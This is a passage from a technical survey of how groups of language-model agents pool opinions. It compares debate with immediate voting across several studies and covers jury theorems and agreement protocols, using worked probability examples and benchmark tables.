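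With Llama 3.1 70B, the probability of the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above every agent's first estimate in 77% of runs, compared with 23% for Qwen3 32B and 27% for gpt-oss-20b. In one Llama run, the probability of COVID rose from 0.60 to 0.93. The agents started with nearly identical beliefs, so logarithmic pooling can't explain the rise either. The gap between models depends on the threshold. At 0.02 instead of 0.10, the probability moves outside the range of first estimates in about 75% of runs for all three models.

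To account for this, Pokharel and Dantu assume that each agent has a hidden belief, b, that pulls on it throughout the discussion:

new opinion = old opinion + α × (neighbour's opinion − old opinion) + β × (b − old opinion).

Suppose two agents both start at 0.60 and share a hidden belief of 0.95. If β is 0.34, the average for Llama, they reach 0.72 after one round and 0.91 after five. Agents that all have the same hidden belief end up at that belief wherever they started. A strong shared leaning has the same effect in the equations of Probine and colleagues.

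A model with more adjustable numbers nearly always fits the data used to set them, so Pokharel and Dantu also predicted runs left out of the fit. The table gives R² for the changes from round to round. A negative value means the predictions were worse than always guessing the average change.

| Model | DeGroot, new runs | Friedkin–Johnsen, new runs | Hidden belief, fitted runs | Hidden belief, new runs |
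|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.61 | −0.94 |

The hidden belief clearly improves predictions only for Llama. It makes them much worse for gpt-oss-20b, whose discussions Pokharel and Dantu describe as essentially averaging. But averaging doesn't describe those discussions well either, since the DeGroot model explains only 13% of the variation in gpt-oss-20b's new runs.

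No agents in the experiment reconsidered alone, so even for Llama, the hidden belief may just be the answer the model tends towards when asked the same question repeatedly. The hidden belief is also not a reliable guide to the correct answer. Llama's groups left the initial range most often but were the least accurate, ranking the correct disease first at the end of 43% of runs, compared with 57% for the other two models.

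In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) gave eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters a record of a conversation in which they had already stated a probability for some claim. He then told them another agent's probability and measured their new one. Depending on the model, 22% to 68% of the new probabilities fell outside the range between the model's earlier probability and the other agent's. Models also changed their answers when they were shown no other agent's opinion. Counting only updates that went against that tendency, 4% to 38% still fell outside the range.

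Agents moved away from the opinion they heard in 5% to 24% of the exchanges where the two opinions differed by at least 0.30. Such a move would require a negative weight, and the DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen models have none.

Dhayalkar used these measurements to simulate groups of 10,000 agents. The network's connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the final average, but the choice of model had a large effect. With four of the eight models, the groups came to accept false claims. Switching between neutral, assertive, hedged and verbose messages, with everything else the same, moved the final average by 0.12 to 0.43, depending on the model.

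The experiments suggest that averaging often describes how agents' opinions move closer together, but a model's own leanings largely determine which opinions they end up with. The strength of those leanings varies by model and topic, which helps explain why the classical models sometimes seem to fit. Most of the evidence comes from small or older models. When stronger models exchange reasons, as in Gao's experiment, the information in their messages may matter more than either averaging or leanings.

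### A jury theorem for agents that copy one another

Copying also affects whether a majority is likely to be right. Braha and de Aguiar (2025), in *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks*, study a group in which α agents always give the correct answer to a yes-or-no question and β agents always give the wrong one. The remaining agents have no information of their own. At each step, one of these free agents picks another member of the group at random and copies its current answer. After many steps, the free agents vote.

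Each free agent is then right with probability α/(α + β). As the number of free agents grows, the probability that their majority is right approaches the probability that a Beta(α, β) random variable exceeds one half. Braha and de Aguiar prove that this limit is always below 1, but is higher than a single free agent's accuracy whenever α > β.

For example, suppose three fixed agents are right and two are wrong, so that a free agent is right 60% of the time. The table compares copying with the earlier figures for independent agents of the same accuracy. Those figures also apply if each free agent consults only one of the five fixed agents, chosen at random.

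| Free agents | Majority right after copying | Majority right without copying |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62.9% | 64.8% |
| 11 | 66.2% | 75.3% |
| 101 | 68.4% | 97.9% |
| Limit | 68.75% | 100% |

Copying makes the free agents tend to be right or wrong together, so even in a very large group most of them are sometimes wrong at once. Adding fixed agents makes this less common, but adding free agents doesn't help. With 30 fixed agents holding the right answer and 20 holding the wrong one, each free agent is still right 60% of the time, but the majority's accuracy in a very large group rises to about 92%.

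In a follow-up, *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, Braha and de Aguiar (2026) prove that the majority is more accurate than a single free agent in every group with an odd number of free agents, provided each free agent is right more than half the time. They also let agents sometimes adopt the opposite of the answer they encounter. If this happens at any constant rate, the accuracy of both the individual and the majority falls towards 50% as the group grows. In the example, if agents do the opposite one time in ten, a free agent's accuracy drops from 60% to 55.7% in a group of 11 and to 51.6% in a group of 101. Some of Dhayalkar's agents did move away from the opinions they heard, although lowering a probability is not the same as switching to the opposite answer.

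The proofs cover groups in which every agent can hear every other. In simulations of other networks, majorities were less accurate when a few well-connected agents acted as hubs, because many others copied them and made the same mistakes. Majorities did better when agents were arranged in a ring and heard only nearby agents. This is compatible with Dhayalkar's finding that the network hardly affects the average opinion, because a majority's accuracy also depends on how strongly the votes are correlated. Designers therefore have a reason to avoid hubs when agents tend to copy one another.

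## Whether debate beats a vote taken at once

Debate takes more computation than a vote. If five agents answer a question and then revise their answers twice, they write fifteen responses, while a vote on their first answers needs only five. The ten extra responses are worthwhile if the revised answers lead to better decisions than a vote on the first ones. Comparing debate with a single agent doesn't show whether they do, because a plain vote usually beats a single agent too.

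### Where debate gained and where it lost

Choi and colleagues compared debate with an immediate vote on seven benchmarks, using five copies of a small model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B. They tried a decentralized debate, in which every agent reads all the others' answers, and a sparse one, in which each agent reads only some of them. They also tried a centralized debate, in which one agent reads the others' answers and writes the updated answer. Each debate ran for two, three or five rounds and ended in a vote.

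With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.05%, the best debate 73.77% and an immediate vote 76.91%. The best debate was decentralized and lasted two rounds. The table gives its results by task, as percentages of correct answers.

| Task | One agent | Best debate | Immediate vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 76.0 | 99.0 |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 87.1 | 88.7 | 94.0 |
| Professional medicine | 78.7 | 80.5 | 79.4 |
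| Formal logic | 49.1 | 55.6 | 54.0 |
| Completing a passage (HellaSwag) | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 81.5 | 85.7 | 83.0 |
| Choosing the reply people preferred (HH-RLHF) | 47.7 | 49.7 | 48.7 |

The vote leads overall only because it did better on arithmetic and word problems. On the other five tasks, debate averaged 70.3% and the vote 69.1%. Debate did better on medicine, formal logic, common sense and HH-RLHF, and tied on HellaSwag. Its gains total only 16 of 1,298 questions, and eight of those 16 are on common sense. In another table, Choi and colleagues report 52.4% for the same debate on formal logic, which would put debate behind the vote on that task.

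With Llama 3.1 8B, the vote won more broadly, averaging 72.42%, compared with 69.90% for the best debate and 62.03% for one agent. Debate beat the vote only on formal logic, by a single question, and on HH-RLHF. Longer debates did worse with both models. Qwen's average in the decentralized design fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five. The centralized design was the weakest, and with both models it averaged less than one agent.

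Giving the agents roles changed the results a little. For the word problems, the five Qwen agents acted as an assistant, a mathematician, a lawyer, an economist and a programmer. The vote still won, with 93.7% against 89.0% for the best debate. For the medical questions, the roles included a doctor and a psychologist, and debate beat the vote by 84.2% to 82.4%, a difference of five questions out of 272.

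Earlier studies had reported steady gains from debate. Choi and colleagues attribute part of the difference from their own results to how researchers extract the final answer from an agent's text. With the extraction method of an influential earlier study, debate scored higher than the vote on GSM8K, 75.3% to 67.0%. When they told the agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, the vote scored higher, 94.0% to 88.7%. The earlier method had counted many correct answers as wrong because the software failed to read them.

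### Beliefs as counts

To explain why debate adds so little, Choi and colleagues model an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. The agent's chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total. (Formally, the agent draws a list of answer probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with these counts as its parameters, then draws its answer from that list.)

Suppose five identical agents each start with a count of 3 for the correct answer and 2 for the wrong one, so each answers correctly with probability 0.6. Every agent then reads all five answers, including its own, and adds them to its counts. If four of the five answers were correct, the counts become 7 and 3, and belief in the correct answer rises to 0.7. If only two were correct, the counts become 5 and 5, and belief falls to 0.5.

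On average, three of the five answers are correct. The expected belief after the round is therefore (3 + 3)/(5 + 5) = 0.6, the same as before. More generally, suppose an agent's counts add up to S, its belief in the correct answer is p, and it reads n answers from agents whose average belief is p̄. Its expected new belief is

(Sp + np̄)/(S + n),

which equals p only if p̄ = p. This is the condition in Choi and colleagues' Theorem 2. If an agent's belief always equals the average belief of the agents it reads, its belief is a martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its present value. Identical agents that all read one another meet the condition in every round, because they start with the same counts and add the same answers.

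When agents hold different beliefs, debate can help some and hurt others. An agent with a belief of 0.5 in the correct answer improves on average by reading peers that average 0.7, while those peers get worse on average by reading it. If every agent reads every other and all the agents' counts have the same total, the average belief is a martingale, so the group as a whole gains nothing on average. In sparse networks, these individual gains and losses can occur even among agents that start out identical, because they read different answers and soon hold different beliefs.

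Expected belief stays constant because a correct answer and a wrong one each add one count. The update doesn't depend on the reasons behind an answer, so on average the correct answer gains support only in proportion to the support it already has.

Choi and colleagues describe the five agents' average accuracy as essentially flat from round to round. Most of the results are, but Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4% in the first round to 40.5% in the fifth. The measurements also seem to start only after the agents have read one another's answers once. On arithmetic, a single Qwen agent got 81.4% right, while the five agents averaged only 54.0% in the first recorded round. Debate seems to have made the agents much worse at arithmetic, which a model with constant expected belief can't explain.

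### How agreement can make the final vote worse

Discussion can make a group less accurate even if it leaves each agent's accuracy unchanged. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68.3% of the time, because the agents that are right outvote some of the errors. If discussion makes the agents unanimous without changing how often each one is right, voting can no longer correct errors, and the group is right only 60% of the time.

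In the count model, the group's accuracy falls gradually with debate. The five agents in the example would be right 68.3% of the time if they voted at once, 66.7% after one round of debate and 66.2% after two. Each round gives them the same new evidence, so their individual accuracy tends to rise or fall together.

The effect reverses on questions that most agents get wrong. If each agent is right only 40% of the time, an immediate vote is right 31.7% of the time, while a unanimous group is right 40% of the time. Discussion that only produces agreement moves the group's accuracy back towards that of one agent, which lowers accuracy when a vote would beat a single agent and raises it when a vote would do worse.

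If unchecked agreement is the problem, debate needs some way of favouring correct answers. Choi and colleagues first tried making any agent that gave the correct answer keep it for the rest of the debate. Qwen's average after five rounds of decentralized debate rose from about 71% to 82.9%. Nobody can use this method in practice, because it requires knowing the correct answer, but it shows how much debate loses when agents abandon correct answers.

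They then used the majority answer as a proxy for the correct one. In one version, an agent kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. In another, each agent adopted the majority's answer with 30% probability. Both versions raised the average accuracy of two rounds of decentralized debate from 73.3% to about 76.3%, still slightly below the 76.9% from a vote taken at once.

### A proof that debate can win

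In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion from a different model. In their model, an agent's answer depends on its interpretation of the task, which they call a latent concept. In the accounting program example, one agent might read the error log as describing a display fault and another as a storage fault. Agents treat one another's responses as evidence about which interpretation is right and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

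The proof that debate beats an immediate vote rests on these assumptions:

- Once an agent has settled on an interpretation, its response depends on nothing else in the task or the discussion.
- Every agent is more likely to answer correctly under the right interpretation than under any other.
- The task itself is more probable under the right interpretation.
- No agent rules out any interpretation from the start.
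- Given the interpretation, the agents' responses are independent.
- At least one first response is more probable under the right interpretation than under any other.

The last assumption provides what Hu and colleagues call an initial seed of correct reasoning. They argue that with this seed, the average agent becomes more accurate in every round, so the final vote is more accurate than the first.

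Neither step follows from the assumptions alone. Bayes' rule multiplies the evidence from all the responses, so other responses can outweigh a seed that favours the right interpretation. If one response favours the right interpretation by two to one and two others each favour a wrong one by two to one, the odds on the right interpretation halve.

The jury theorem implies that, for independent agents that are usually right, the majority's lead in accuracy over the average agent grows with group size. If each agent is right 60% of the time, the lead is 8.3 points with five agents and approaches 40 points as the group grows. Hu and colleagues, however, treat the first majority as only slightly more accurate than the average agent, and suggest that the difference becomes negligible in large groups. To beat an immediate vote, debate has to raise the average agent's accuracy by more than the first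 majority's lead, unless the agents' errors remain independent enough for the final vote to correct them.

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, seven copies of one model acted as judges, for example deciding which of two replies better followed an instruction. They debated for up to ten rounds. The table shows how many percentage points debate gained or lost compared with an immediate vote.

| Benchmark | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
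|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench (plausibility of sports statements) | +0.8 | +0.3 | −4.4 | −7.8 |
| JudgeBench (comparing replies) | +1.9 | +2.1 | +0.2 | −1.9 |
| LLMBar (following instructions) | +4.1 | +1.0 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +2.3 | +1.5 | −3.9 | +1.4 |
| MLLM-Judge (images) | +1.3 | +1.1 | −0.5 | not tested |
| JudgeAnything (images) | +2.3 | 0.0 | −0.8 | not tested |

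Gemini scored higher with debate on all six benchmarks. Most of these gains are no larger than the reported standard errors (about 2 to 6 points), but gains on all six would be unlikely if debate made no difference. The losses for Qwen and Llama show that the theorem can't hold for every group of agents.

On JudgeBench, Hu and colleagues also counted how many of the seven judges were right after each round. By the second round, usually either all seven were right or none were. Voting adds nothing when all the judges agree, so Gemini's gains must have come from judges moving towards the right answer more often than away from it.

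Hu and colleagues also tested a debate in which agents argued for opposite sides before a judge. With Gemini, this scored 1 to 12 points lower than an immediate vote on all five benchmarks. They suggest that such a debate gives the wrong side an equal chance to persuade the judge.

### When to start a debate

In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) argue that the two theories are compatible because they describe different situations. Choi and colleagues proved that identical agents that treat all answers alike gain nothing on average from discussion. If one agent has a clearly better response and the others can recognise it, discussion can spread that response.

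Their system tries to hold discussions only in the second situation. A leader agent first answers alone. If the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer indicate confidence, the system stops there. Otherwise, the leader consults other agents one at a time. It asks one to challenge the answer and, if it is still unsure, asks another for support.

Yoa and colleagues prove that this raises accuracy above that of the leader alone by at least

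P(unsure) × ρ × δ.

Here ρ is the chance that a consulted agent supplies correct reasoning when the leader is unsure, and δ is the leader's minimum gain in accuracy from reading it. With ρ at 0.5, δ at 0.2 and a leader who is unsure about 30% of questions, accuracy rises by at least 3 percentage points. The result also assumes that consulting agents who supply no correct reasoning doesn't lower the leader's accuracy on average. Choi and colleagues' agents often violated this assumption by giving up correct answers.

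The theorem doesn't compare the system with a vote. The system's main measured benefit is efficiency. Yoa and colleagues report that it is about as accurate as systems with several agents, while using about 1.3 times as many tokens (units of text) as a single agent.

### Confidence and diverse first answers

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, kept the count model and changed two parts of it. First, they made the starting answers more varied by drawing ten from the language model and choosing five that included as many different answers as possible. This raised the share of debates that began with at least one correct answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B.

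The added assumption is that a debate is at least as likely to succeed when it starts with more distinct answers. That isn't obvious, because choosing for variety discards information about how common each answer was. If seven of the ten answers are correct and the three wrong ones all differ, the chosen five contain two correct answers and three wrong ones, so the correct answer's share falls from 70% to 40%.

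Second, each agent rated its confidence from 0 to 10. Zhu and colleagues assume that more confident answers are more often correct and that agents give them more weight. In the earlier example with counts of 3 and 2, suppose each correct answer adds 0.8 to its count and each wrong answer adds 0.6. The expected belief in the correct answer then rises from 0.60 to about 0.63 in one round, instead of staying constant. This makes the belief a submartingale, a process whose expected next value is at least its present value.

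Language models are often confident when they are wrong, so Zhu and colleagues trained the agents to report their confidence accurately and to use the confidence that other agents report. The table gives the average gain in percentage points over an immediate vote, across their eight sets of results.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse first answers | +1.2 | +0.9 |
| Trained confidence | +1.6 | +2.2 |
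| Both | +2.4 | +2.5 |

Diverse answers alone scored more than 2 points below the vote on MMLU as a whole with each model, so the gain isn't reliable. The combined method beat the vote on all eight sets with both models.

These comparisons favour debate in two ways. The diverse debates used ten first answers, while the vote used only five. The training could also have improved the agents' answers directly, and the published table doesn't include a vote among the trained agents before they debated. Some of the gain may therefore come from more samples and better agents rather than from the exchange of confidence.

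### Training agents to use a debate

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, avoided the second problem by comparing votes and debates among the same trained agents. They add a term to the count model for an agent's "private critique", its own assessment of the arguments it has read. The expected belief then changes in each round by

δ/(S + C),

where S is the total of the agent's counts before the round and C is the amount the round adds to them. The symbol δ, which has a different meaning in Yoa and colleagues' formula, is the critique's expected support for the correct answer minus the support it would give if it merely reflected the agent's current belief. If δ is zero, the belief is a martingale again.

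In the example of agents with counts of 3 and 2, suppose the critique adds one more count, which goes to the correct answer 80% of the time. Then δ is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and the expected belief rises by 0.2/(5 + 6), from 0.600 to 0.618. Even if δ stays the same, the next round adds only 0.2/17, or about 0.012, because earlier evidence makes beliefs harder to move. The agents' answers also become more alike, which weakens the final vote. Liu and colleagues use these two effects to explain why debates often improve at first and then get worse.

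To increase δ, the researchers trained models on their own disagreements. The model solved a math problem several times, then read two of its solutions and answered again. Training rewarded correct answers at both stages. The method usually worked best when one of the two solutions gave the model's most common answer and the other gave its second most common.

The table shows the average accuracy of five agents on four sets of competition-style mathematics problems, before and after one round of debate. Ordinary training rewarded agents only for solutions they wrote alone.

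| Model and training | Immediate vote | After debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary | 32.8 | 33.6 | +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, debate | 34.1 | 35.8 | +1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 52.8 | 52.9 | +0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, debate | 54.2 | 57.7 | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary | 54.2 | 53.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, debate | 56.7 | 61.6 | +4.9 |

This is good evidence that agents can learn to gain from debate, since each row compares the same agents before and after they read one another's work. It doesn't show that debate is the best use of extra computing. One round among five agents takes ten responses. Liu and colleagues also took a vote over many independent solutions from the debate-trained Qwen3-8B, which averaged 65.0%, compared with 61.6% for debate. The vote used 32 solutions per problem on three of the four sets, so the two methods didn't use equal computing, but a designer should try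 a larger vote before using debate.

### Checking the proposals

A vote ignores a correct answer if too few agents give it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, measure how much a debate gains by recovering such answers. They divide questions into those where the first vote is right, those where it is wrong but some agent has the correct answer, and those where no agent has it. Debate's net gain over the vote is then

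Debate's gain in accuracy over an immediate vote is the share of all questions it corrects minus the share it spoils. It can correct questions where the right answer was outvoted and questions where no agent had the right answer at first. It can spoil questions where the vote was right. For each of these three groups, the share corrected or spoiled is the group's share of all questions multiplied by the fraction of the group that debate corrects or spoils.

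Suppose a vote gives the right answer on 70 of 100 questions. On another 20, at least one agent has the right answer but is outvoted, and on the last 10 no agent has it. If debate corrects six of the 20 and one of the 10 but makes four of the 70 wrong, it gains three questions overall. When the vote is already right on most questions, debate can cancel its gains by making even a small share of those answers wrong.

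This equation is exact and holds without assumptions about how agents think. To explain how debate might recover a correct answer that was outvoted, Zhao and colleagues extend the count model with "verification evidence", which is what agents learn by checking the proposed answers. Checking raises belief in the correct answer only if that answer's share of the new evidence exceeds its current share of belief. If one agent proposes the correct answer, three propose the same wrong one, and the agents favoured neither beforehand, checking must give the correct answer an advantage worth more than two votes for it to overtake the wrong one.

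The experiments compared methods that used about the same amount of computing. With Qwen3-4B, an ordinary debate among four agents averaged 74.8% over eight sets of questions, while a vote on 20 independent answers averaged 71.6%. Most of the difference comes from 60 questions on moral topics, where debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. On the other seven sets, debate averaged 78.3% and the vote 77.5%.

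Zhao and colleagues also tried to bring more correct answers into debates. They made many copies of a model, each with small random changes to its weights, and selected four that complemented one another. One selection method, which needed no answer key, raised the score on the moral questions to 63.3%. It did slightly worse than ordinary debate on two of the three reasoning benchmarks, so its benefit also depends heavily on the task.

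### Voting or consensus after a discussion

Agents that discuss a question still need a way to settle on an answer. Kaesberg and colleagues compared seven decision methods while keeping the rest of the discussion the same. Voting methods did 13.2% better than the others on reasoning tasks, and consensus methods did 2.8% better on knowledge tasks.

Voting may work better on long problems because agents can go wrong at different steps, so their wrong answers are scattered and easily outvoted. Requiring agreement could let one persuasive mistake spread through the whole group. A question of fact involves fewer steps to get wrong, and asking every agent to approve the answer adds another check.

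Groups that voted also had to talk for longer, so the decision method wasn't the only difference. Longer discussion is unlikely to explain why voting did better on reasoning tasks, because Kaesberg and colleagues found that more rounds before a vote lowered accuracy. It may partly explain why voting did worse on knowledge tasks. Adding agents, unlike adding rounds, improved results.

Every group in this study discussed the question before deciding, so the results can't show whether the groups should have discussed it at all. But they are consistent with Choi and colleagues' finding that a designer who wants a vote should hold it early.

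### Whether the results hold for stronger models

Choi and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with larger models. With five copies of Qwen2.5-32B, the vote scored 94.3% on the GSM8K word problems and the best debate scored 94.0%. Both scored 86.7% on HellaSwag. With three copies of GPT-4, the best debate scored within about one percentage point of the vote on each of four benchmarks.

These results support voting less than they seem to. On HellaSwag, one copy of Qwen2.5-32B already scored 86.2%, so neither voting nor debate had much effect. On arithmetic, GPT-4's vote was right 99.7% of the time, so debate had almost nothing to correct. Stronger models will leave little room for improvement on more benchmarks, and designers can't use those benchmarks to find out which method is better on harder questions.

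Where there was room for improvement, size alone did not predict which models gained from debate. Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model that Hu and colleagues tested, gained on five of six benchmarks, while the larger Qwen and Llama models had mixed results. Zhao and colleagues found a lasting gain for Qwen3-4B but not for Qwen2.5-3B, which is only slightly smaller but belongs to an older generation. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-8B gained from debate only after being trained for it.

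The martingale theorem applies to models of any size if the agents only count one another's answers. Stronger models are better at checking arguments, so they are more likely to go beyond counting in a way that favors correct answers. Gemini's gains fit this, as do the gains from training. But none of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026, and the sizes of the gains and losses measured on small models are a poor guide to how those models would perform.

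The evidence on small models is more useful for deciding what to measure. A company can save its agents' first answers, count the votes, let the same agents debate, and count again. To see whether any gain came from the agents reading one another's answers or only from extra computing, it can also take a vote on as many independent answers as the debate used responses. All the agents in these experiments had the same information about the question, so voting without discussion lost little. It loses more when each agent knows something the others don't.

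## Combining information that different agents hold

A vote records which answer each agent prefers, but not how strong that agent's evidence is. When agents hold different evidence, a vote can discard the most important evidence.

Suppose the company knows the fault in its accounting program is in either the import module or the saving module and considers the two equally likely. Agent J has a test log that is nine times as likely if the import module is faulty. Agents K and L each have a customer report that is twice as likely if the saving module is faulty, and the three pieces of evidence are independent. J puts the probability of an import fault at 90%, while K and L each put it at 33%, so the majority votes for the saving module. But the combined evidence favours the import module by 9 to 4 (9 × 1/2 × 1/2), a probability of 69%.

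Log-odds weights don't help if they reflect only the agents' track records. J has the best evidence in this case, but J, K and L may be right equally often over many cases. Averaging the three probabilities gives 52%, which favours the right module but understates the evidence for it.

Discussion can do better even if the agents exchange only probabilities. J reports 90%, and K infers that J's evidence favours the import module by 9 to 1. K combines this with its own evidence and reports 82%. L knows that K's figure already includes J's evidence, so it adds only its own and reports 69%. J and K can then adopt L's figure. If L had treated the two reports as separate evidence, it would have counted J's test log twice and arrived at 95%.

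### Why agents with the same starting beliefs should agree

A fact is common knowledge between two agents if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two agents have the same prior probabilities, and the probabilities they now give to an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal.

The proof starts by supposing that two agents have the same prior, and that it is common knowledge that the first gives an event a probability of 0.7 and the second gives it 0.6. Both agents then know that the true situation belongs to a set of possible situations, in all of which the first agent would report 0.7. The probability of the event given the whole set must therefore be 0.7. The same reasoning about the second agent makes it 0.6, which is a contradiction because the agents share a prior.

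In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman points out that the proof also needs assumptions usually left out when the theorem is stated. For example, it must be common knowledge that the agents share a prior and that each updates it by the rules of probability. Two copies of a language model may well start from similar beliefs, but neither has much reason to assume that the other updates correctly.

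Aumann's theorem doesn't explain how agents reach common knowledge. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) showed that they can reach it by taking turns stating their probabilities and revising them. Each statement rules out some observations the speaker might have made. If the number of possible observations is finite, the process must end in agreement.

The agents may seem to make no progress before they agree. For any number n, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed how to construct a case in which both agents repeat the same conflicting probabilities for n − 1 steps and then agree. The repetitions are informative because they rule out observations that would have made the speaker change its mind by then. A system that stopped a debate as soon as nobody revised an answer would end such a discussion too early.

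Agents who already agree can also gain from talking. A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* describes a coin that is equally likely to favour heads or tails and lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. The coin is tossed twice, and two agents each see one result, chosen at random. Each agent knows which toss it saw but not which one the other saw. If both saw heads, both think it 90% likely that the coin favours heads. When one reports this, the other raises its probability to 94%, because the report may be based on a different toss. If they also told each other which toss they saw, their probability would be 99% for different tosses and 90% for the same one.

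### How agents can agree and learn nothing

Suppose two fair coins are tossed, and two agents each see a different one. They are asked whether the coins match. Whatever an agent sees, the other coin is equally likely to match or not, so both agents report a probability of one half. These reports agree and give neither agent a reason to revise its estimate. If each had named the side it saw, both would have known the answer.

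The same thing can happen in the accounting program. Suppose one agent has read the code that writes saved files and another has read the code that opens them. Each piece of code uses either the old file format or the new one, and files become corrupted if the formats differ. If all four combinations are equally likely, each agent puts the chance of corruption at 50%, and telling each other these probabilities won't change either estimate.

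Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases are rare in a mathematical sense. If each coin lands heads 51% of the time, an agent that sees heads reports a 51% chance of a match, and one that sees tails reports 49%, so the report reveals the coin. But this works only if the agents calculate exactly and the listener can infer the coin from a difference of two percentage points. Language models are unlikely to do either reliably, so the problem is probably much more common for them.

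### Agreement protocols for imperfect agents

It is hard for any real agent to reason perfectly from a shared prior. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) replaced this requirement with a condition that ordinary machine-learning methods can meet. In their protocol, two parties take turns predicting a number between 0 and 1 until their predictions differ by at most ε. They then learn the correct answer and move on to the next case.

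The condition is called conversation calibration. Across all the cases in which an agent predicts 0.7 in a certain round, just after the other party predicted 0.4, the average outcome must be 0.7. For every other pair of predictions, the average outcome must likewise equal the agent's prediction.

This is enough to make the parties agree. If 0.7 is right on average, moving from 0.4 to 0.7 lowers the average squared error by 0.3², or 0.09. Every disagreement larger than ε therefore lowers the error by more than ε², and since the error can't fall below zero, large disagreements must run out. Over a long series of cases, the parties agree within

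1/(ε²δ) rounds

in all but a share δ of the cases. Their final predictions are also more accurate than the first predictions of either party.

Two agents that exchange predictions need at most 1,000 rounds to agree within 0.1 in 90% of cases. If they exchange recommended actions instead, the bound is 1/(εδ), where ε limits how much worse each agent considers the other's recommendation than its own, and δ is the share of cases in which that limit may be exceeded. With both set to 0.1, the bound is 100 rounds. Both bounds are worst cases, but they are far above the two to five rounds of a typical debate.

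Agreement still doesn't guarantee that the parties have pooled their information. Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, found a condition under which it does, relative to a chosen class of predictors. The condition is that whenever some predictor in the class that uses both parties' information beats a constant guess, a predictor that uses only one party's information also beats that guess, if only slightly. The coins violate this condition if the class contains every possible predictor, because seeing both coins reveals the answer but seeing only one doesn't help.

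Linear predictors, which add up weighted pieces of information, meet the condition. Two parties that exchange only predictions can therefore become as accurate, in the long run, as the best linear predictor that uses all the information they both hold. For the coins, the best linear predictor also always guesses one half, so the guarantee holds but promises nothing better than that guess.

The same researchers proved that going back and forth is sometimes necessary. In one of their examples, the best predictors are all linear, yet no way of combining the parties' first predictions, including voting and averaging, matches the best joint predictor. This is a stronger argument for discussion than any in the debate experiments. The main practical obstacle is that the parties learn to be calibrated from a long series of similar cases with known answers, which a company facing an unusual decision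 won't have.

### Exchanging probabilities between language models

Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, tried this approach on language models. Two agents had to find the path through a six-by-six maze, and each could see only half of the cells. They exchanged either proposed moves or probabilities for the possible moves, and succeeded only if they got every move on the path right.

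In theory, exchanging probabilities should work better than exchanging only proposed actions. Shi and colleagues describe a task in which agents that exchange exact probabilities gradually pool all their evidence, while agents that exchange only proposed actions never get beyond the first speaker's first piece of evidence. In a version with three pieces of evidence, the agents that exchange only actions choose differently from what the full evidence supports in a quarter of cases.

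The language models didn't show this advantage at first. For GPT-5, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, exchanging stated probabilities was no better than exchanging moves, and for GPT-4.1-mini it was only slightly better. The researchers then trained a small network on 100 mazes to correct the stated probabilities, using the previous message as well as the current one. After four rounds, all four models had success rates at least twice as high as with uncorrected probabilities.

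Part of this gain came from correcting preferences for moving up or left. The exit was always at the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that replaced every preference for up or left with an even split between down and right did about as well as the trained network. For GPT-5, the network did slightly better than this rule, so it seems to have corrected more than the preferences for up or left.

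Sending complete written answers worked worst. Both models tested solved almost no mazes this way, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of them when it saw the whole map. Explanations helped a lot in Gao's staffing experiment, where each agent had only one short fact to pass on, but half a maze is hard to describe in words. The best kind of message probably depends on how easily an agent can state what it knows.

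### Voting against one's own evidence

In an earlier example, nine agents who all considered a version safe had reason to vote against releasing it. Austen-Smith and Banks showed that this is a general weakness of the jury theorem in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1996). Even when all voters want the right answer, it may not be rational for one voter to follow their own evidence if the others follow theirs.

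The weakness is especially harmful when some evidence is much stronger than the rest. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a fault exists, and three agents each run a separate test. Each test finds an existing fault 40% of the time and never gives a false alarm. An agent whose test finds nothing puts the probability of a fault at 37.5%, so its honest vote is "no fault". If all three agents vote honestly, the majority detects an existing fault only 35% of the time, although at least one test finds it 78% of the time.

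An agent whose test found nothing can improve on this by voting "fault" anyway. Its vote matters only if the other two agents disagree, which means one of them has found the fault. But if all three agents reason this way, they all vote "fault" whatever their tests show.

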